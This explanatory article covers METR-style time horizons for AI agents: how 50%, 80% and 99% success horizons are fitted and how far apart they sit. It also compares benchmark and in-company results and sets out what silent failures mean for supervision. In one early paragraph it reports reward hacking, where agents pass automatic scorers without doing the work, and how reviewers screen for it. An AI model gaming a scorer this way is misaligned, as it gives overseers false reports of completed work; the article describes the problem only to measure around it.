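# The gap between median and high-reliability task completion in AI agents, and what it means for oversight

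## What does it mean to say that an agent completes a task at 50, 80 or 99 percent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command-line terminal or a web browser. Agents write software, run experiments and look for security flaws, often with nobody watching each step. They fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. An agent that completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours may reach 99 percent success only on tasks that would take minutes or seconds. The ratio between those two task lengths is the agent's reliability gap, and it affects how closely people need to supervise the agent.

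In one task used by METR, a nonprofit institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, an agent must work out from a few examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes. Each attempt by the agent, from start to finish, is called a run. If the agent makes eight runs and six end with a working script, its success rate on this task is 75 percent. Runs with the same instructions can end differently because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change the result.

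In METR's tests, a program usually decides whether a run succeeded. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains that each task consists of instructions, starter materials and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets a threshold at roughly human level and counts any lower score as a failure, even if the agent completed most of the task.

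An agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. A "success" therefore means that the output passed the scorer's test and that no reviewer caught the agent cheating.

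### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent's success rate on one task is a poor guide to its success rate on others. METR puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long a skilled person takes to do each one. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which its predicted success rate falls to a chosen level. The 50% horizon, or median horizon, is the length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% and 99% horizons are shorter because they require higher success rates.

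The current suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single-step questions that take a person seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, and five are research-engineering problems of about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues give these examples of the range:

| Human time | Task |
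|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom graphics-chip code |

For most tasks, the human times come from paid professionals with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the HCAST tasks, METR pays bonuses for finishing and for beating the other participants. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. The original paper used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

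METR has no usable human time for some tasks, because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded, so it uses an estimate from an expert or researcher instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the share of such tasks at 29 percent. They make up most of the longest tasks, since METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

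Task length, the unit of measurement, is therefore imprecise. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling choices, estimates that 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR also leaves out attempts by people who fail, though a failed six-hour attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

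### Reading horizons off one curve

Each agent attempts each task several times (eight in the original paper, six in METR's current procedure). METR then relates success to the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate and t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting sets the other two numbers separately for each agent, so that the observed successes and failures are as likely as possible. Each task counts for less in the fit if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

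The number h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p comes out at one half. The number β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds make it easier to picture. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so with β at 1 a task twice as long has half the odds. A larger β means a steeper fall. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

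horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 50 percent the bracket is 1 and the answer is h. For 80 percent the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter.

The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons is 4^(1/β), which depends only on the slope, β. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours if β is 2, two hours if β is 1, and only thirty minutes if β is 0.5. An agent's reliability gap therefore can't be inferred from its median horizon alone, even when that horizon is long.

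The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is just under five minutes for the version with β = 1. METR does not publish 99% horizons because its suite has too few tasks to estimate them precisely.

A horizon is read from a curve fitted to measured success rates on many tasks. Where few tasks lie near the horizon, it is an extrapolation. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately, and an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks.

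Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few tasks that the best agents still fail. METR labels horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current task suite. METR staff were still describing this problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that measuring those skills was becoming more difficult.

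The method also assumes that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well on average, since Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in success rates averaged across models. But Nguyen and Fithian, who allowed for a nonlinear relationship, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

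### What a horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, regardless of how long the agent takes, though people often read it as meaning that the agent can work alone for eight hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. A series of separate short tasks doesn't count as a long one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

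In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, the curve gives the average success rate over tasks of a given length, drawn from a given population of tasks. A horizon therefore doesn't guarantee a success rate on any particular task. An agent's success rate on a single task can be far from the average, and it always completes some tasks and always fails others.

Part of the spread has to do with what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored tasks on 16 features of real work that benchmarks often leave out, such as novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. Controlling for task length, each additional feature cut the mean success rate by roughly 8 percent. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. The researchers guess that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

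Task length also depends on who is being timed. METR times professionals who, like new hires, are unfamiliar with the task's context. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a maintainer would finish a "two-hour task" in 7 to 24 minutes. A manager who judges task length by how long the team's veterans take will therefore overestimate what the agent can do.

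Horizons do not always carry over to other kinds of work. The METR author's note reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, where poor perception hinders the models. Length may not be the right measure for some sets of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success. The METR author does not know why the two were uncorrelated.

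Success rates vary widely even within one company's research work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Models that lead benchmarks can also fall short at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

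### Comparing models and handing over work

The 50 percent level is a sensible choice for comparing models. The slope drops out of the formula there, and an agent often succeeds and often fails on tasks near its median horizon, so a modest number of tasks can locate that point. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly notes that METR needs a mix of tasks a model can and can't solve to bracket its ability. Errors in the human times also affect comparisons less than they affect individual horizons, because they tend to push every agent's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler's variations moved individual horizons a good deal but changed the estimated doubling time of horizons by less than 10 percent.

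Somebody deciding whether to delegate a task to an agent needs a different number from the 50% horizon. An agent given twenty tasks at its 50% horizon will fail ten on average, and at its 80% horizon it will fail four. At its 99% horizon, if failures are independent, about one batch of twenty in every five or six will contain a failure. The METR author says that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. When mistakes have serious consequences and the output is hard to verify, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile.

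How much those failures matter depends on whether anyone notices them. A benchmark scores every run, but most workplaces have no equivalent. A silent failure is one that neither the agent nor the surrounding system reports, such as a script that runs without error but drops a tenth of the records. Only a check, meaning an inspection of the agent's work by a person or an automatic test, will find it. A monitor is a person or program that reads the records of an agent's runs and flags problems. An intervention is when a person stops, corrects or redirects the agent during a run.

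A success rate measures how often an agent fails but not the severity of its failures, meaning how much harm they do. A misnamed file and a deleted database each count as one failed run.

Engineers also describe when failures happen, using the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 10 percent per hour of human time. It would complete a one-hour task 90 percent of the time and a two-hour task 81 percent of the time, and its 50% horizon would be about six and a half hours. If the hazard fell or rose during the task, the curve would be different, and so would the advice about when to check on the agent.

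Agents with longer horizons should need fewer interventions, but this may save less human work than it appears to. The METR author expects that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human time.

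## How large is the gap between 50 and 80 percent, and is it closing?

For most of the agents METR has tested, the 50% horizon is four to seven times as long as the 80% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it is about eleven times as long. The gap was not closing in early 2026, and it may have been widening.

The table below lists some leading models in order of release. Most of the 50% horizons, with their 95% confidence intervals, come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its old and new task suites. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives the 80% horizons for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The median horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

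| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 20 min | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 h 49 min (48 min to 3 h 55 min) | 15 min | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min) | 32 min | 5.4 |
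| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) | a little over 1 h | about 11 |

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. METR computes them by bootstrapping, drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. Dividing these bounds by the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes gives ratios of about 4 and 45. This rough range is not a confidence interval for the ratio, since both horizons come from the same curve and their errors are linked. Still, the data for Claude Opus 4.5 are compatible with a ratio of about five, like that of OpenAI's models.

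Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the ratio between the two horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, an agent's 50 and 80 percent horizons would both double, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

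Changes to the test matter more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the same GPT-5 model's median horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Such a penalty can flatten a curve and so widen the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. In the table, only the Claude Opus 4.6 row uses the new suite and the correction, so its ratio isn't strictly comparable with the others.

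### Failures on short tasks

A ratio of 5 corresponds to a fitted curve with a slope, β, of about 0.86, and a ratio of 11 to a slope of about 0.58. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore much shallower than the one for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and its 80% horizon was slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Some of this comes from a few odd failures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed every task that takes a person less than a minute, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 also completed only about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and sixteen hours. A logistic curve can't dip and recover, so the best fit to results like these is shallow. Grok 4, which had the largest ratio of any leading model before Claude Opus 4.5, failed tasks that take a person two seconds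 and two minutes.

The slopes may hardly differ between agents. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method with one that gives every agent the same slope, and the shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, every agent has the same ratio, and the jump from five to eleven disappears. Better prediction on average doesn't prove that every agent has the same slope, but it's a reason not to rely much on any single model's ratio.

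### Whether the two trends match

METR says the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but the difference in hours keeps growing.

OpenAI's models fit this expectation well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, their ratios stayed between 4.3 and 6.8, with no clear trend. The median horizon grew from a few minutes to nearly three hours in that time, so the 80% horizon must have grown by a similar factor.

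The gap widened between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The median horizon grew six- to eightfold, depending on which suite is used for o3's figure, while the 80% horizon grew a little more than threefold. This compares only two models, and a different pair would give different numbers. METR's expectation held for more than two years of data but looks doubtful for the months after.

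The gap can also be expressed as a delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a median horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Leading models therefore took about a year to go from completing half of one-hour tasks to completing 80% of them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is about eight months when the median horizon stays 5 times as long as the 80% horizon, and about twelve months when it stays 11 times as long. A company whose agent completes half of some kind of task could use these delays to estimate roughly when a later model will complete 80%, provided that growth continues and the company's tasks resemble METR's.

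Some forecasts expected faster growth at 80 percent. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI, drew on METR's data, and one version of its curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out in August 2025 that GPT-5, at 25 minutes, was far below that. The best 2025 model in the table reached 32 minutes.

### METR's longer tasks

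By spring 2026, METR's task suite could no longer reliably measure the leading models. On May 8, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A ratio for this model would mean little, because a small change in a handful of long tasks could move its median horizon by many hours.

METR also tested an early version of the model, from February or March, rather than the one Anthropic announced in April. Britain's AI Security Institute later found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses the launch version's score on a capability index to estimate its median horizon at 40.3 hours, and notes that METR's test suite could not have confirmed a number that high.

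In November 2026 METR introduced a new task suite, TH2. It includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

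A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January results, had estimated the same rate and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to shift more of their computing budgets to reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November. In January, Cotra had forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

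These headline numbers are median horizons, so they don't show whether the gap has changed since February. With a 40-hour median horizon, the 80% horizon would be eight hours if the ratio is 5 and about 3.6 hours if it is 11. Either would be a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon.

Models did worse on work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

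An 80% horizon is of limited use to a manager because most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning has improved models most on work of that kind, namely coding and mathematics. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Code that passes every test can still need hours of cleanup before anyone would merge it.

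### OpenAI's and Google's own work

OpenAI and Google have both published data on how their agents do on employees' real work, and OpenAI's data is more detailed. For its November 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated how long each research task would take a person and how often agents finished without human help. A task therefore doesn't count as a success if a researcher corrects the agent once, whereas METR scores only the final output of an agent working alone.

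EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

These rates are all well below 80 percent, so the 80% horizon must lie at much shorter tasks. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two bands, treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough estimate. The last three rows of the table are an illustrative calculation, not OpenAI's figures.

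| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (OpenAI's estimate) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (OpenAI's estimate) | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | about 13 min | about 16 min |
| Ratio (calculated) | 4 | 8 |

By this calculation, the median horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed, much as happened with the two Claude models on METR's tasks. But moving each October rate by one percentage point, in opposite directions, gives a ratio anywhere from 6 to 13 and an 80% horizon from 9 to 25 minutes. The March estimate is about as uncertain, so the 80% horizon could have grown a good deal or shrunk. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

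An agent's success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for running finished models. When a curve combines easy and hard types of work, some short tasks fail because they belong to a hard type, and some long ones succeed because they belong to an easy type. This makes the combined curve shallower than the curve for either type alone and widens the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. A team that uses agents for only one type of work could see a smaller gap than the company-wide figures suggest.

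The low rates don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim two months earlier, in September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that the system works under human direction, and a system can complete some tasks of several days with that help while failing most tasks of several hours without it.

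Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on October 13, 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the card and OpenAI's post to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from the two bands.

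### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's benchmark figures are estimates, since METR had not measured the models. Naam starts with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and converts it into an estimated METR horizon at 80 percent success. He then divides that estimate by the same model's horizon from the company's own work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Horizons taken from the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

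Naam also makes a comparison with the best models available from any company on September 1, 2026. Their estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This comparison is hard to accept because even if the median horizon were only 5 times the 80% horizon, it would be more than 130 hours, or over three working weeks. METR's November update puts recent models at about one working week, if the press accounts refer to the median horizon.

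The comparison for the same models is more reliable. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is about six and a half hours, a plausible 80% horizon for an agent with a median horizon of one working week. The conversion from index to horizon is still uncertain for the strongest models, because METR's old suite could not measure their horizons and so could not show whether the relationship holds for them.

A larger problem is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers in a small test on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, then a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. That would reduce Naam's figure of 33 to between 2 and 7. Nobody has timed newcomers and insiders on the same OpenAI tasks, so the size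 of the adjustment is a guess, but it could account for most of the discrepancy.

Some real tasks may also be impossible as assigned, for instance because a file is missing or the experiment can't work, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon far more than the median. If a tenth of assignments at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With a slope of 1, that halves its 80% horizon. If a fifth are impossible, the agent can't reach 80 percent at any useful length, so it has no 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but an employer can't easily do the same.

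Benchmarks and company data also define success differently. OpenAI's measure would not count a task as done without help if a researcher stepped in, even if only because the agent was slow or the researcher had changed the plan. Some of the "failures" in company data would therefore have been successes on a benchmark.

Even so, Naam is right that a benchmark's 80% horizon doesn't carry over to office work, which makes it a poor guide to delegation. A manager at OpenAI cares how often agents finish the company's own tasks, including the vague and broken ones, and the company's data measure that directly. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. But a factor of 33 is too uncertain to use as a conversion rate, and much of it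 may come from how people estimate task length.

### Comparing agents with people

People fail at long tasks too. METR recorded how often its contractors succeeded as well as how long they took, so their success curve can be fitted and compared with an agent's. One analysis of METR's data proposes defining the horizon as the task length where the two curves cross, which is the longest at which the agent is still at least as reliable as the people METR tested.

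For GPT-5, the curves cross at about four and a half hours, roughly twice its median horizon. On tasks a little shorter than that, GPT-5 fails more than half the time, and METR's contractors fail even more often. The fixed standards of 50 and 80 percent don't show this comparison. The contractors' own 80% horizon was shorter than 25 minutes, a figure that would make an agent sound unreliable.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same method gives a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. According to the analysis, this number should not be taken seriously. It is so large because the model's curve is shallow and has almost the same slope as the contractors' curve, and nearly parallel lines cross very far away if they cross at all.

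An invented example shows how sensitive the crossing point is to the difference in slopes. Suppose an agent's odds of success on one-hour tasks are 1.5 times a person's, but its curve is steeper, so its advantage shrinks with each doubling of task length. If the slopes differ by 0.5, the curves cross at a little over two hours. If they differ by 0.1, the curves cross at about 58 hours, and if they differ by 0.01, at a task length greater than the age of the universe. The agent performs identically on one-hour tasks in all three cases, and no benchmark could measure slopes precisely enough to tell 0.01 from 0.1.

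The human curve is also uncertain. It predicts that METR's contractors would succeed on only about 22 percent of the longest tasks in the suite, and METR has cautioned that the contractors may not have had enough incentive to keep going. The analysis therefore tried a stronger baseline, in which well-motivated professionals succeed about twice as often on those tasks. With that baseline, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

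The same instability affects the trend. Measured against the contractors, the horizon of leading models doubled every 1.9 months, while the median horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. The growth is faster partly because the agents' slopes are approaching the human slope, so the crossing point rises sharply even when success rates improve only modestly.

By late 2025 the best agents seem to have been about as reliable as METR's contractors on METR's tasks. Whether they were as reliable as professionals with a strong reason to finish depends mostly on the longest tasks, and METR has measured human times for few of those.

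## What can be said about success at 90 and 99 percent?

Any 99% horizon for a leading agent is an extrapolation, because METR's suite has too few tasks to measure one. METR says the extra tasks needed would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore means fitting a curve to results at middling success rates and extending it to rates where few results constrain it. Several curves fit about equally well, but for an agent with a 12-hour median horizon, they give 99% horizons ranging from a few seconds to ten minutes.

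### Three curves

The simplest curve has only one adjustable number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, took the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. With a constant hazard rate, success decays the way a radioactive substance does:

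p = (1/2)^(t/h)

As before, p is the success rate, t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon, which here acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares its success rate. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to get every one right. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

On this curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the median horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord drew the curve over METR's charts for six agents and found it fit roughly as well as METR's own curves, with one number to adjust instead of two.

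A constant hazard rate did not fit the results of METR's human contractors. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes, or that the human curve mixes contractors of different ability.

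In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe when parts fail. It has a second adjustable number, the shape k:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for people.

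These estimates changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as the special case with one. By Ord's reading, the agents' values of k cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved.

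If a person and an agent had the same median horizon, the person's lower k would make them better at very long tasks and worse at very short ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, humanlike k, because its median horizon was unusually long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's estimate instead put its k near those of the other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". There may be too little data on any single model to estimate its k reliably.

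The third curve is METR's logistic, with median horizon h and slope β. Its hazard also falls with task length when β is 1 or less. Ord reports that the logistic fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but he still leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

### A worked example

The table applies each formula to a hypothetical agent with a 12-hour median horizon. The numbers are illustrative, but the agent resembles Claude Opus 4.6, which has a median horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of 0.61 in Zhao's fit.

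| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3.9 h | 1.8 h | 71 min |
| 90% | 1.8 h | 31 min | 18 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 s | 20 s |

The columns differ by a factor of about three at 80 percent success and about thirty at 99 percent. A team that needs 99 percent success can delegate ten-minute tasks if the first column is right, but almost nothing worth the effort of describing to an agent if either of the others is right.

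The exponent, k or β, accounts for most of this. On the logistic curve, the failure rate is (t/h)^β divided by 1 + (t/h)^β. For a short task, the denominator is close to 1, so the failure rate is roughly (t/h)^β. The Weibull failure rate for a short task is about 0.69 × (t/h)^k. Cutting failures tenfold therefore requires shortening the task by a factor of 10^(1/k) or 10^(1/β), which is 10 when the exponent is 1 and 46 when it is 0.6.

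For a one-minute task, the constant hazard predicts about one failure in a thousand runs, while the two curves with an exponent of 0.6 predict 13 and 19 failures. With the same exponent, the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons differ by less than a factor of two. But raising the exponent from 0.6 to 0.9, the range of Hamilton's estimates for leading agents, lengthens the Weibull 99% horizon more than tenfold, from 37 seconds to six and a half minutes.

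The exponent also affects how quickly short tasks become reliable. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a version of the half-life essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that lowering the hazard by some factor lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve. This is exactly true only when the hazard is constant. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon 3.2 times as long. On the same curve, when horizons double, the failure rate on a given short task drops by only a third, whereas it would halve under a constant hazard.

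The wait for high reliability therefore also depends on the curve. In a 2025 essay, Ord assumed a constant hazard and a doubling of horizons every seven months, which put the 99% horizon about four years behind the median. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in the most recent reports, a constant hazard gives a delay of 22 months. The two curves with an exponent of 0.6 give 37 and 40 months. A thirtyfold difference in the 99% horizon thus amounts to about a year and a half of progress if horizons at every success rate keep growing equally fast, which they may not have done in early 2026.

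### Ord's factor of twenty

Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the logistic one. In the table above, the Weibull horizon is nearly twice the logistic one. Both comparisons are correct, because the table uses the same exponent for both curves, while Ord compares curves fitted separately to the same results.

Near the median, a Weibull curve falls more steeply than a logistic curve with the same exponent, so it needs a lower exponent to fit the same data. The two slopes match at the median when the Weibull exponent k is about 0.72 times the logistic exponent β. For the table's logistic curve, k is then about 0.43, which gives the Weibull curve a 99% horizon of a little over two seconds.

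In Zhao's fits on METR's older task suite, the leading models have slopes between 0.88 and 1.11. With those slopes and a k of 0.6, the logistic 99% horizon is 6 to 18 times as long as the Weibull one. The top of that range is close to Ord's figure. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" and adds that much useful work needs 99% reliability.

### How well the data separate the curves

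Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard curve in a March 2026 note for METR. They included a Weibull curve, a logistic curve with one slope for all models, a logistic curve capped at 99.5 percent, and several methods that assume no formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent.

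Much of the variation comes from very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below the median horizon, and METR's fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure is three times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9 percent as when it is 90 percent. Because agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, these penalties flatten the entire fitted curve.

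Barry demonstrated the effect by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The edited results are better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula moves the 99% horizon from about 20 seconds to about four minutes, so a handful of odd failures can change it more than tenfold.

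Barry then tested how well each curve predicts new results by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best. The Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well, so this test does not show which of them is best.

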